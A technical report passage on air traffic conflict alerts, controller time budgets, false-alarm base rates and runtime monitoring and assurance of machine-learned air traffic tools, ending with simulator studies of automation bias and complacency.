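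Descending is quicker. At 2,000 feet a minute, an aircraft gains 1,000 feet of vertical separation in 30 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to establish the descent, which leaves the controller about 60 seconds to spare. This agrees with the PASS simulations, in which vertical instructions were typically more effective than horizontal ones. Turning both aircraft by 30 degrees would also help, by reducing the required distance from 19.3 miles to ten. In the recorded occurrences, though, the instructions to the two aircraft were ten seconds apart on average.

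This pair would lose separation only 20 seconds before a collision. *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, a paper on automated ways of separating aircraft, puts TCAS resolution advisories at roughly 20 to 35 seconds before a predicted collision. An advisory could therefore come up to 15 seconds before this pair loses separation. The controller's time to act ends once the crew reports the advisory, possibly while the aircraft are still almost nine miles apart.

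### An aircraft that leaves its level

In the second case, one aircraft is level at 34,000 feet and another is passing overhead at 35,000 feet. The lower aircraft starts to climb at 2,000 feet a minute without clearance and covers the 1,000 feet between them in 30 seconds. Separation is lost almost as soon as the climb begins, so the time budget has to be measured up to a possible collision.

If detection takes ten seconds, as assumed before, the aircraft has climbed 333 feet when the alert appears. It climbs another 333 feet before the controller speaks and the last 333 while the pilot is responding, which leaves no time for the manoeuvre. A test for imminent conflicts might save five seconds of detection, and urgent wording might save another three. Together, they would leave about 270 feet.

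TCAS has a better chance because the aircraft are inside its usual range of warning times from the moment the climb starts, and pilots in the PASS study who reacted to a resolution advisory took five seconds on average. The controller's instruction could arrive when the crew is already following the advisory, and a vertical instruction may then contradict it. Aveneau and colleagues propose that controllers use horizontal instructions whenever the situation allows, because TCAS advisories are only vertical. But they also found that vertical instructions usually work better, so the right choice depends on how much time is left.

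A longer horizon would not help, because while the aircraft is flying level the prediction has nothing to extend except level flight.

For a climb that continues too far, designers can choose how early the alert comes. In the case of the airliner cleared to climb to 34,000 feet beneath traffic at 35,000, software that uses only the climb rate might predict a conflict as the airliner passes 30,000 feet, two minutes before it is due to level off. In most such cases the airliner levels off and the alert is a nuisance. If the software also uses the cleared level, it predicts that the airliner will stop at 34,000 feet and gives no alert. But if the airliner doesn't stop, the alert comes only as it passes its cleared level, and the controller is back in the 30-second case.

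EUROCONTROL asks providers to consider this trade-off in the safety case for the alert. Some aircraft automatically send down the level that the crew has selected on the autopilot. Using that level avoids much of the weakness of relying on the one the controller has typed in. The ground system can also compare the two and show the controller any mismatch before the aircraft reaches either level.

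### When an AI recommendation caused the conflict

The average of ten seconds from alert to instruction comes from conflicts in which no AI tool was involved. A controller who has accepted an AI recommendation to climb to 36,000 feet has reason to believe the climb is safe, and may check whether the alert is false before giving an instruction. If the tool still displays the climb as conflict-free, the controller has to choose between two automated outputs that disagree.

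The PASS study did not measure this extra delay. It also dropped a planned real-time experiment with controllers and pilots for lack of funding. The table below assumes a delay of 15 seconds to show how sensitive the time budget is to it.

| Step, in seconds | Head-on, one aircraft turns 30° | Head-on, one aircraft descends | Aircraft leaves its level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 120 | 120 | 30 | Horizon to loss of separation; in the last case, time to a possible collision |
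| Detection and confirmation | 10 | 10 | 10 | Assumed |
| Noticing, understanding, choosing | 10 | 10 | 10 | Average in the PASS study |
| Radio call and pilot response | 10 | 10 | 10 | Average in the PASS study |
| Manoeuvre | 72 | 30 | A few more | Calculated; 15 seconds of the turn assumed |
| Override time left | 18 | 60 | Less than 0 | |
| After 15 seconds spent tracing the error to the AI tool | 3 | 45 | Less than −15 | Assumed |

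The head-on pair gets a quarter of a mile closer with each second spent on diagnosis. With the turn, the extra 15 seconds would leave an average controller almost no time to recover from a blocked radio call or a misheard instruction.

The controller can separate the aircraft, for example by telling one to descend, without knowing what caused the conflict, so training and procedures could put the instruction first and the explanation second. This is harder if the tool has the authority to act, because it might issue the same climb instruction again, and the controller must then stop the tool as well as the aircraft's climb. Choosing an instruction may also take longer if the tool has arranged the surrounding traffic according to a plan the controller has not followed closely, because the controller must check that a descent would not create a conflict with a third aircraft.

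The flight data can make the alert earlier or later. If the controller enters 36,000 feet as the new cleared level, an alert that uses cleared levels can predict that the climb will cross the traffic at 35,000 feet and warn early. If the tool sends 36,000 to the cockpit while the ground system still holds 34,000, the same alert does not trigger until the aircraft passes 34,000. The time allowed for the pilot to respond probably still applies fairly well with AI tools, at least when the instruction comes by voice, because the crew hears the same words from the same controller. The ten seconds allowed for the controller are a much less safe assumption.

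### Why a longer horizon brings more unneeded alerts

A five-minute horizon would give more warning in the head-on case, but small errors grow the further ahead the software projects. If it misjudges an aircraft's climb rate by 500 feet a minute, its predicted altitude is wrong by about 330 feet after 40 seconds and by 1,000 feet, the full vertical separation minimum, after two minutes. If it misjudges the direction of an aircraft flying at 450 knots by three degrees, the predicted position is off by about a quarter of a mile after 40 seconds and 0.8 miles after two minutes.

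Planned changes in flight path add to the uncertainty because linear prediction does not account for them. Most aircraft continue on their current path for 20 seconds, but over several minutes they level off, turn onto an approach or follow an instruction that the controller has planned but not yet given. A longer horizon also brings more pairs into range. A head-on pair can trigger a two-minute alert at 35 miles, but must be within 15 miles to trigger a 40-second alert.

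EUROCONTROL accepts that a provider may have to limit the maximum warning time to keep nuisance alerts down. Better information about what pilots and controllers intend makes it easier to combine longer warnings with fewer nuisance alerts. In the PASS simulations, optional features such as using the cleared or selected level reduced the rate of nuisance alerts per flight hour by a factor of between three and about 50, depending on the system. An AI tool that shared its planned clearances with the alerting system might also reduce nuisance alerts, but the alerts would then depend on the plan they are supposed to check.

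### One real danger in 10,000 pairs

Even a very accurate detector will give mostly false alerts if real danger is rare. Suppose one monitored pair of aircraft in 10,000 is in real danger, and the detector alerts for 99% of dangerous pairs and 1% of safe ones. Among a million pairs, it will alert for 99 of the 100 dangerous pairs and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. About 1% of those 10,098 alerts will be correct.

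In general, if *p* is the share of pairs in danger, *h* the hit rate and *f* the rate of alerts for safe pairs, the share of alerts that are right is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% in the example hardly changes this share. For half of the alerts to be right, the detector would have to alert for only about one safe pair in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in the example. Suppliers who advertise a system as "99% accurate" leave out the share of alerts that are right, which matters most to the controller.

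The coarse filter instead raises *p*, the share of pairs that are dangerous. If it removes nine-tenths of the safe pairs and none of the dangerous ones, and the detector keeps its hit rate and its 1% false-alarm rate on the rest, about 9% of alerts are right. The detector would probably do worse than that, because the filter removes the easy cases. The same arithmetic applies to any warning of a rare event, including a performance monitor that looks for failures of an AI tool.

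These numbers are invented, and the share of unneeded alerts in real systems also depends on what the provider counts as danger. Aveneau and colleagues grade conflicts by how much separation would have remained if the controller had done nothing. A conflict is "major" or "serious" if less than half of the minimum would have remained, "significant" if at least half but less than four-fifths would have, and "minor" if more would have remained but still less than the minimum. A provider that wants to prevent every infringement would want an alert about a pair that would have kept 90% of the minimum, but one that wants alerts only about possible collisions would consider it a nuisance.

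The study team proposes a standard under which fewer than 80% of alerts are nuisance alerts, as the provider defines them. (The proposal's wording is ambiguous, but the simulation results behind it are for the share of alerts.) This is a high limit. The team chose it because existing types of system could meet it, in some cases only with optional features added, so it reflects what is achievable more than what controllers can work with.

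### What a missed, late or unneeded alert costs

If the alerting system misses a real conflict, the controller may still see it, and TCAS may still warn the pilots if the aircraft carry it. Otherwise, the two aircraft could collide and everyone on board could die. An unneeded alert does far less harm, mainly taking a few seconds of the controller's attention. In the base-rate example, there are 101 unneeded alerts for every correct one. Assuming each takes ten seconds to check, the controller spends about 17 minutes checking safe pairs for every correct alert.

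Even if only one alert in 100 is right, alerting is worthwhile on average as long as a missed alert does at least 99 times as much harm as an unneeded one, which is surely true for a possible collision. But this calculation treats the alerts as independent. Controllers learn from each alert how much to trust the next, and a controller who has dismissed 100 of them may be slower to react to the 101st. The effective hit rate is the detector's hit rate multiplied by the chance that the controller responds in time, and that chance may fall as unneeded alerts accumulate.

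Unneeded alerts can also prompt needless instructions, which use radio time and may create another conflict. Very short alerts are a particular problem because they generally end before a response could have taken effect, so the PASS study proposes that fewer than 20% of alerts in relevant conflicts should last less than 20 seconds. Aveneau and colleagues also think that too many short or interrupted alerts damage controllers' confidence, though they base this on experience gained during the work, not on their statistics.

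A late alert can be worse than none. In the study's safety analysis, alerts that come late because of tight parameter settings should occur fewer than about ten times per 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about 21 for alerts missing for the same reason, and 120 for an excessive rate of nuisance alerts. The limit on late alerts is strict because a late alert can prompt the controller to give an instruction just before a resolution advisory that contradicts it. These limits are generic and rest on conservative assumptions, so a provider would need its own local data to use them, but their order is useful to designers of AI warning systems who might otherwise assume that any warning is better than none.

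### Tuning alerts to the airspace

Aircraft near airports fly more slowly, turn more often and may need only three miles of horizontal separation instead of five. A single set of alert thresholds would be too sensitive near airports or too late in cruise. The PASS study sorted the settings used in Europe into several groups, based on what the provider wanted from the alert.

| Airspace and aim of the alert | Horizontal threshold | Vertical threshold | Prediction horizon |
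|---|---|---|---|
| Around airports, mainly to prevent collisions | 1.5–2 miles | 500 feet | 40–60 seconds |
| Around airports, also to protect separation | 2.9–3 miles | 725–740 feet | 40–50 seconds |
| En route, mainly to prevent collisions | 2.5–3.7 miles | 500–700 feet | 55 seconds |
| En route, also to protect separation | 4.9 miles | 750 feet | 70 seconds |
| En route, to prevent any infringement | 4.9–5 miles | 800 feet | 90–120 seconds |

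Even the most cautious settings use a vertical threshold of 800 feet, below the 1,000-foot separation minimum. Aircraft routinely pass each other 1,000 feet apart, so a threshold at the minimum would leave no tolerance for small altitude errors.

At the tightest en-route setting, with a threshold of 2.5 miles and a horizon of 55 seconds, the safety net detects the head-on pair when they are 16.25 miles apart. After the same delays as before, one aircraft begins to manoeuvre at 8.75 miles, 35 seconds before they would collide. TCAS may issue its first advisory at about the same time. If one aircraft turned 30 degrees, they would pass about 1.3 miles apart. A descent would give them 1,000 feet of vertical spacing just in time, but they would lose separation before reaching it.

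The simulations suggest the same thing. With the tightest, collision-focused settings, horizontal instructions alone did not prevent the hazard often enough to meet the study's proposed standard, and combined alerts from the ground and from TCAS became more frequent. But these settings alerted up to 100 times less often in the milder conflicts, while all the settings had similar alert rates in the serious and major ones. The more cautious settings reduced infringements at least fivefold compared with no alert, and their results depended less on how quickly people reacted. However, the main comparison used fixed response delays for controllers and pilots, so it could not show whether people would start to ignore systems that alerted more often.

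EUROCONTROL calls each volume of airspace with its own settings a region. A large airport may need separate approach and departure regions, switched according to the runway direction, and each holding stack may need its own region. Providers usually underestimate how many regions they need, and EUROCONTROL recommends doubling the first estimate if they have tested it with a model and at least tripling it if they have not. It also allows different parameters when the system has lost one or more radar stations.

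Adjusting parameters is only one way to reduce unwanted alerts. The guidelines say technical and operational staff should start by studying recordings of the traffic that triggers them together, since engineers alone might choose a solution that makes no sense to controllers. At the Semmerzake control centre in Belgium, EUROCONTROL analysed the alerts, tuned the parameters and modelled specific solutions to the nuisance alerts. Military formations and large numbers of tracks without transponder data made this unusually difficult. Problems with formations usually require new logic because parameter changes don't solve them.

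Alert thresholds are tuned on samples of existing traffic. If an AI tool routes aircraft closer together or has them level off in unusual places, thresholds that used to produce few nuisance alerts may produce many. A provider that introduces such a tool should therefore retest the alert on traffic that the tool has helped to arrange, even if the alert itself has not changed.

### What severity stages can fix

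Two severity stages let a provider use a long warning horizon without sounding an alarm for every uncertain prediction. The first stage might be a silent colour change 120 seconds before the predicted conflict, and the second a sound at 55 seconds if the conflict is still predicted. This gives the controller time to resolve the conflict before the alarm sounds.

In the base-rate example, about 1% of first-stage alerts are right. If a second test with the same hit rate and error rate checked only the aircraft pairs flagged by the first, about half of its alerts would be right, provided the two tests made independent mistakes. But in a real system both stages use the same tracks and perhaps the same cleared levels, so a wrong input at the first stage is often still wrong at the second. The second stage does improve on the first when the doubt was about what the aircraft would do, because by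 then they have either levelled off or not.

Stages also add no time when an aircraft suddenly leaves its level, because the alert goes straight to the second stage and the controller has the same few seconds as before. The early stage helps only if controllers use it. If nearly all first-stage alerts clear without action, a busy controller may reasonably wait for the second-stage sound, which leaves 55 seconds of warning instead of 120.

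## How a monitor can tell that an AI tool is failing

A performance monitor, which checks the AI tool and not the traffic, needs several checks because no single one catches every kind of failure. The tool's input data may be missing or corrupt, or the traffic or weather may be unlike its training data. The tool may also gradually become outdated, answer too late, or give a wrong answer with high confidence.

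Research on monitoring machine-learning components in air traffic management is at an early stage. Much of the engineering evidence comes from other uses, such as landing cameras, drones and simulated traffic lights, where the backup is usually another computer program.

### Bad data, late answers and unfamiliar conditions

The simplest monitors check data before the tool uses it. If radar updates arrive every six seconds, an airliner at 450 knots should move three-quarters of a mile between them. Two successive positions three miles apart imply a speed of 1,800 knots, so the monitor can reject the track without any information about how the tool works. This kind of check misses data that is wrong but plausible, such as a cleared level entered as 36,000 feet instead of 34,000.

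A monitor can use a timer to catch late output. If a prediction treats a 30-second-old position as current, it places an airliner flying at 450 knots 3.75 nautical miles behind its real position. The timer has to start at the time of the radar measurement. If it starts when the tool receives the data, the monitor will accept a prompt answer based on old positions.

An operating-range check compares current conditions with those the engineers designed the tool for. Project Bluebird, a British research project, has built a digital model of UK airspace that includes a learned predictor of flight paths. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), the model covers the London area centre's airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, simplifies the more changeable airspace below, and leaves out military flights except where they affect civil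 traffic. If a provider built an operational tool on this predictor, a monitor could flag any flight outside those limits. Such rules are fairly easy to verify, but they don't reveal gaps in the training data within the permitted range.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for these gaps by comparing each new input with the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a learned system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector measures four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and rejects the image if any value is at the far extremes of what the training images contained. The paper tests the detector on images with added fog, blur and noise. These changes don't affect the aircraft's recorded position and attitude, so an operating-range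 check on those values can't detect them. Detecting them requires a monitor that examines the image.

For an air traffic tool, the properties might be wind speed, climb rate and the number of aircraft in the sector. Testing each one separately misses unusual combinations of common values, such as a common wind direction and a common runway that the airport rarely uses in that wind.

An AI tool can fail in unfamiliar conditions that look easy. In *RADICS*, Wheatman, Chen and colleagues trained an AI system to run simulated traffic lights with 500 vehicles an hour on every incoming road. When they cut the flow to 100 on all roads but one, average speed under the AI fell to 3.4 metres a second, compared with 5.9 under a simple timed cycle. A monitor that checked only for heavy traffic would have missed this. Dario and colleagues point out that novelty is also only a rough guide to error, because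 a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones.

### Confident errors

When a model fails on familiar input, the monitor has to detect the failure from the model's internal signals or output. The most obvious sign is a low confidence score, but neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers. Other methods estimate uncertainty separately, for example by running several models and measuring how much they disagree. This comparison works less well if the models share training data, because they may all make the same mistake.

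An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a tool draws regions that should contain an aircraft's future position 90% of the time, about 90 in 100 aircraft should turn up inside them. Keane and colleagues include a calibration measure in their framework for Bluebird's predictor. The framework lists evidence the project still has to produce, and they do not yet claim to have shown that the model is accurate enough for its intended uses.

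Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration in bad weather. Suppose a tenth of predictions are for flights in storms, and only half of the predicted regions for those flights contain the aircraft. If the regions for all other flights contain the aircraft 94.4% of the time, the overall figure is still 90%. A provider would have to check storms separately, and probably each sector and aircraft type as well.

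An independent conflict check works regardless of the tool's confidence. Before the controller sees a recommended climb to 36,000 feet, a separate program projects the climb with a conventional aircraft-performance model and calculates the distance to every nearby aircraft. If any distance falls below the separation minimum, the program blocks the recommendation. Bluebird's digital model can already run a standard performance model, Base of Aircraft Data, as well as its learned predictor.

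This check misses errors in any data it shares with the tool. It also examines only the clearances the tool recommends, so it gives no warning when the tool overlooks a conflict and recommends nothing. If its predictions are cruder than the tool's, it needs wider margins and will block some good recommendations.

Dario and colleagues evaluate monitors by how many dangerous cases they filter out, how many they let through and how many safe cases they wrongly reject. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 40 are wrong. A monitor that blocks 30 of the wrong ones and a tenth of the correct ones lets 10 wrong recommendations through and blocks 96 correct ones. About three-quarters of its interventions are unnecessary, the same base-rate problem that affects conflict alerts.

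### Comparing predicted with flown paths

A gradual loss of accuracy is hard to see in any single output. As airlines buy new aircraft or change how steeply their aircraft climb, a predictor trained on older flights gets slightly worse each month. A monitor can store each prediction and later compare it with the aircraft's path on radar. If the average error for one aircraft type keeps growing, engineers should investigate and perhaps retrain the tool. They must not keep resetting the monitor's normal range from recent data, or the range will drift with the tool and the monitor will never alert.

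The comparison also has to allow for new instructions. If the controller directs an aircraft around a storm, the aircraft leaves its predicted path even though the prediction was sound when the tool made it.

A related kind of monitor compares what people said on the radio with what the aircraft then did. In *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) turn radio calls and surveillance data into a list of timed events and test it against rules from ICAO's procedures. One type of rule has the form **G**(α → **F**≤δ β), meaning that whenever α happens, β must follow within δ seconds. If α is a descent instruction and β is the pilot's readback, the monitor reports a violation when the readback doesn't come in time. It also reports which obligation the crew or controller failed to meet and which observations support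 that finding, so a controller can check it.

On real traffic, the whole system reached an F1 score of 0.85 against violations that people had marked independently. (F1 combines the share of reports that are right with the share of violations found, so a system with 85% on both would score 0.85.) The rule-checking part gave the expected answer in all 1,495 synthetic situations, so most of the errors on real traffic probably arise earlier, when speech recognition and a language model turn radio calls into events.

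Luvini and colleagues built the monitor to check controllers and pilots, not an AI tool. It could be easier to apply to a tool that sends clearances by data link, because those messages are already text. But an aircraft that follows a bad clearance doesn't break any rule about following instructions, so the monitor would still need to be paired with a conflict check.

### A predictor in a storm

For example, an airliner is climbing beneath another aircraft that is flying at 35,000 feet, and an AI tool recommends a climb to 36,000 feet. Using the forecast wind, the tool predicts that in five minutes the airliner will pass 34,000 feet at the point where the two paths cross, and that the other aircraft will then be six miles past that point. Just as the controller accepts the climb, the other aircraft enters a storm with a headwind 30 knots stronger than forecast. It falls half a mile further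 behind the prediction each minute, so after five minutes it is only 3.5 miles past the crossing point and the two aircraft lose separation.

One possible monitor compares each radar position with the prediction made a minute earlier and allows an error of 0.3 miles. The error reaches this limit after 36 seconds. The monitor then waits until five radar updates in a row exceed the limit, which takes another 24 seconds. Another monitor checks five-minute predictions. These normally have larger errors, so the limit is 1.5 miles, and the error takes three minutes to reach it.

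Both monitors report only that predictions in the area have become unreliable. The controller still has to find the clearance that depends on those predictions, which is assumed to take a minute in the table. A conflict alert identifies the pair of aircraft directly, and its prediction already includes the effect of the extra headwind because it uses speed measured from the radar track.

| Step, in seconds | Monitor of one-minute predictions | Monitor of five-minute predictions | Conflict alert alone | Basis |
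|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until loss of separation | 300 | 300 | 300 | Assumed |
| Problem becomes detectable | 36 | 180 | 180 | Calculated; 120-second horizon for conflict alert |
| Confirmation | 24 | 24 | 10 | Assumed |
| Finding the climb and choosing an instruction | 60 | 60 | 10 | Assumed; average in the PASS study for conflict alert |
| Radio call and pilot response | 10 | 10 | 10 | Average in the PASS study |
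| Levelling off | 20 | 20 | 20 | Assumed |
| Override time left | 150 | 6 | 70 | |

In this example, the slower monitor is worse than having only a conflict alert. A better display would solve much of the problem. If the monitor listed the clearances that relied on the faulty predictions, and the controller needed ten seconds instead of 60, the controller would have 56 seconds to spare instead of six. The faster monitor will raise more unneeded alerts, because ordinary gusts can also cause errors of 0.3 miles over a minute.

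The conflict alert column is based on the most cautious settings in use in Europe. With settings aimed mainly at preventing collisions, the alert might not go off, since the aircraft stay more than three miles apart. If a new forecast includes the stronger wind, an input check might act before any of these alerts by withholding the climb before the controller accepts it. The check can't detect the problem if the forecast stays wrong.

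### Runtime assurance

Engineers have a standard design for using a component that they can't fully certify. They surround it with simpler, trusted components that limit what it can do. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain this design, called runtime assurance, as contributors to the revision of an industry standard for drones. It works as follows:

1. The complex function, such as a learned autopilot, produces an output.
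2. An input manager validates incoming data and checks that different measurements are consistent. It passes only trustworthy data to the other protective components.
3. A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the complex function, or of the whole system, with a trigger threshold. Designers set this threshold inside the safe limits, so that there is still time to recover.
4. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, the monitor commands a switch to replace the complex function's output with that of a recovery function, which is the trusted backup.
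5. The recovery function keeps the system in a safe state, perhaps with lower performance. The monitor may later give control back to the complex function.

The protective components need the same level of assurance that the complex function's job would have required. In every condition in which the complex function will operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the system safe. If either is missing for a condition, the designer has to add it or rule out operation in that condition.

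Wheatman and colleagues tested a version of this on their simulated traffic lights, with the timed cycle as the backup. The unfamiliar traffic averaged 3.4 metres a second under the AI alone. A monitor that reacted to falling speeds raised the average to 4.7, and one that simulated the next 100 seconds of traffic raised it to 5.1. Neither matched the 5.9 achieved when the timed cycle ran throughout, because the AI had already caused some congestion before the switch.

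An automatic backup can also take over gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an F-16 fitted with software that mixes the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre. The safe manoeuvre's share rises from zero to one as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the software kept the aircraft within its altitude, boundary and acceleration limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The flights tested the method only against a human pilot's commands, but it is also meant to guard against an AI system's. The method works because the backup is always running and can respond almost at once.

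### When the backup is a person

The scope of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) states that the practice may apply to aviation ground systems and that a human may perform the recovery function. In one of the standard's examples, an automatic function takes over if a learned autopilot tries an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can also disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

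A human backup needs a much earlier trigger. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the standard's two editions, includes the 2017 definition of recovery time as the time from the first input until the aircraft is safe again, including human response time if a person is involved. A pilot who has been watching the instruments may respond in seconds, but a controller taking over a sector from an AI tool first has to work out what 20 aircraft are doing.

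*Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, a NASA literature review by Edwards and Lee, explains why controllers need time to take over from automation. A controller who has only been supervising must build a picture of the traffic, identify any problems and form a plan before giving the first useful instruction. If the automation doesn't show that it is in difficulty, the controller may not realise that someone needs to step in.

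Providers introduce automation partly to fit more aircraft into a sector, so if it fails, the controller may face more traffic than anyone could handle manually, however quickly they react. If a sector can hold 22 aircraft with the tool but only 15 without it, then in runtime assurance terms it has no recovery function for the other seven. The provider must either limit traffic to what the controller can handle alone or have a way to reduce it before the tool stops.

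Engineers say a system degrades gracefully if a failure reduces what it can do without stopping it altogether. One definition in the review adds that the system must stay safe until demand has fallen to what it can still handle. A plan for withdrawing an air traffic tool therefore has to include reducing the traffic.

Edwards and Lee, in *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, interviewed 12 retired controllers from California, nine of them from the Oakland en-route centre, to learn how controllers already cope with failures. The controllers first described failures from their own careers. They then considered an imaginary sector with 20 aircraft in which a thunderstorm blocked several routes, the data link failed, or both happened together. All 12 were volunteers, and the interviews recorded their experience and opinions but did not measure their performance. The discussion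 concerned conventional equipment, not AI tools.

The controllers reported that the effect of a failure depends on whether they expected it, how suddenly it came and how long it lasted. When bad weather is forecast, supervisors can start planning 24 hours ahead. A sudden radar failure leaves little time to respond, but everyone notices it. Gradual problems, such as rising workload, give controllers more chances to adapt but are easier to overlook. A slow decline in an AI tool's predictions would probably be a gradual problem of this kind, so an early warning would be especially useful.

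Edwards and Lee also found that failures combine. A storm increases the controller's work because aircraft need new routes, and it may make an AI predictor unreliable at the same time. A provider that tests the loss of the tool only in calm weather will underestimate how hard it is for controllers to take over.

### Warn, withhold, hand over or shut down

Lowering the displayed confidence disrupts the controller's work least. The tool might draw a wider band around a predicted path to show that two paths could meet. This suits a prediction that is uncertain but still useful. A figure such as "70% confident" helps less, because it doesn't show which way the prediction might be wrong or how much extra spacing would cover the error.

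Withholding an output protects the controller from a recommendation that has failed a check. The display has to show that the system has withheld something, since the controller could otherwise take an empty space to mean that no action is needed. Withholding also leaves the tool with the routine cases and the controller with the difficult ones, perhaps several at once in a storm, after less practice at solving them.

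If the problem affects the whole sector, the controller needs notice before taking over. Suppose the sector has 22 aircraft, the controller can manage 15 alone, and one aircraft leaves each minute. The handover takes seven minutes if no more aircraft enter, or 14 if they enter at half the rate they leave. Two minutes' notice from a performance monitor would be enough to stop one bad climb but far too little for this handover. During the handover, the tool could continue with the functions that still work while traffic managers hold back new flights.

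An immediate shutdown makes sense when continuing to use the tool is more dangerous than losing it, for instance if it is sending clearances based on corrupt position data. Designers can make the shutdown less disruptive by letting controllers turn off the tool's authority to act without turning off its display. The controller could then stop all new clearances immediately but still see a list of those the tool has already sent.

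The system also needs a rule for when the tool may return. Wheatman and colleagues found that when they monitored only for falling speeds, control kept switching between the AI and the timed cycle, because the AI took over each time traffic recovered and then failed again. They required the AI to wait at least 60 seconds, and current and predicted speeds to be good, before it could resume. Repeated switching would be much worse for a controller, who would have to rebuild the traffic picture each time, so a supervisor should probably decide when to restart the tool. ASTM treated repeated use of the backup during one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly.

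### When the monitor fails with the tool

Like a conflict alert, a monitor adds little protection against a fault that also affects the monitor. If an aircraft's radar position is wrong, comparing its predicted and flown paths doesn't help, because the record of the flown path comes from the same radar. In the storm example, radar is enough to expose the tool's mistake because the error is in the forecast wind. A monitor's independence therefore has to be assessed separately for each kind of fault.

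Two copies of the same program will usually fail on the same unusual input, as the primary and backup systems did in the 2023 UK flight-planning failure. A second AI model trained on the same flights could have the same gaps, even if another company built it.

A small weakness shared by a tool and its monitor can account for most of the risk. Suppose the tool makes one dangerous recommendation in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100 of these. If the failures are independent, one recommendation in 100,000 is dangerous and gets past the monitor. But suppose a tenth of the dangerous recommendations come from bad data that also make the monitor miss them. The rate of missed dangerous recommendations then rises to about one in 9,200, roughly 11 times as high. Improving the monitor's performance on the other nine-tenths would hardly change that rate.

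Nagarajan and colleagues require designers to protect the monitor from corruption by unassured data. While revising the standard, the working group even discussed whether the complex function's output should pass through the input manager before reaching the monitor. Complete separation would be expensive in a control centre, which often has one main surveillance picture and one flight-data system. A cheaper measure is to compare inputs from different origins, such as cleared and selected levels.

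### Whether a checked tool has to be reliable

Drogoul and Palanque (2024) argue in *Over the Loop, Inside the Loop or Outside the Loop?* that AI has not reached the very high reliability that safety-critical air traffic tasks require. Their example is a machine-learning system from a 2023 paper that looks for debris on runways. Its best accuracy was about 93.8%, or one error in 16. The individual counts look worse for safety, because the system found 1,566 objects but missed 215, about one in eight of those present, and reported 134 that were not there. Newer vision systems may do better, but a higher average score on test images would not by itself show that a system is reliable enough for a runway.

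Advocates of runtime assurance argue that the learned component doesn't have to be reliable enough on its own. In its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the avionics company Collins Aerospace accepts that the component may still contain surprises, but claims that monitors and a safe alternative keep them from affecting safety. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor and the backup, which can be simple enough for engineers to verify.

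The reply is convincing for outputs that are easier to check than to produce. Finding a good climb among 20 aircraft is difficult, but checking whether one proposed climb keeps its distance from the others is mostly geometry. Runway debris detection is harder to check, because the monitor would have to find an object itself to know that the detector had missed it. Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so the check might require a different sensor or a person who inspects the runway.

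An AI tool's reliability still matters when a monitor checks its output. If a tool that makes 30 recommendations an hour is wrong once in 16, even a perfect monitor will block about two an hour, and the controller has to solve those cases without help. Wheatman and colleagues add that their method requires a safe or at least acceptable alternative, and that no single decision can be allowed to lead to total failure. A monitor that reacts to worsening results would act too late to prevent such a failure. One clearance into the path of a nearby aircraft can cause a collision, so a monitor for an AI tool that issues clearances has to check each one before it reaches the crew.

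## Controlled experiments with imperfect alerts and recommendations

If a bad recommendation gets past every automatic check, the controller is the last person who can stop it. Simulator experiments can measure how often people succeed, because the researchers know when the automation is wrong. The main experiments with controllers used conventional automation or scripted advice, so they are better evidence of how people react to imperfect advice than of how a machine-learned tool would fail.

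### Following bad output and rejecting good output

A controller might follow a bad recommendation from an AI tool, such as clearing an airliner to climb through another aircraft's path, or reject a good one, such as a safe turn, and work out a different turn instead. The first error can end in a loss of separation, while the second mostly wastes time.

An experiment needs to measure both how often participants follow bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones, because they could avoid the first error by rejecting everything and the second by accepting everything. Gaube and colleagues describe the goal as appropriate reliance, which means intervening when the output is wrong and trusting it when it is right.

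*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) measures the two errors separately, in cadets at the US military academy at West Point and in members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw the answer of an AI decision aid and could then change their own. The researchers defined automation bias as switching to an incorrect answer that the aid had recommended. The rate was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Such a large difference is a good reason not to apply either figure to controllers.

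That experiment covered only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong information. People also make errors of omission, missing a problem because the automation did not point it out. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, the tendency to check automation too little because it has worked well so far. In air traffic control, the risk is automation bias when an AI tool recommends a dangerous climb, and complacency when it fails to flag two converging aircraft.

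### A conflict aid that sometimes failed

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid for dealing with conflicts between aircraft. In one experiment, a reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In another, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict less well with it than when they worked manually.

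Controllers miss some conflicts under any system, but here they did worse with the aid than without it. Complacency is a likely reason. A controller who expects software to flag conflicts may search the display less thoroughly and so be less likely to find one that the software has missed. This explanation doesn't depend on how the software works, so the result probably also applies to a machine-learned conflict detector. A better detector would fail less often, but controllers might also search less when using it.

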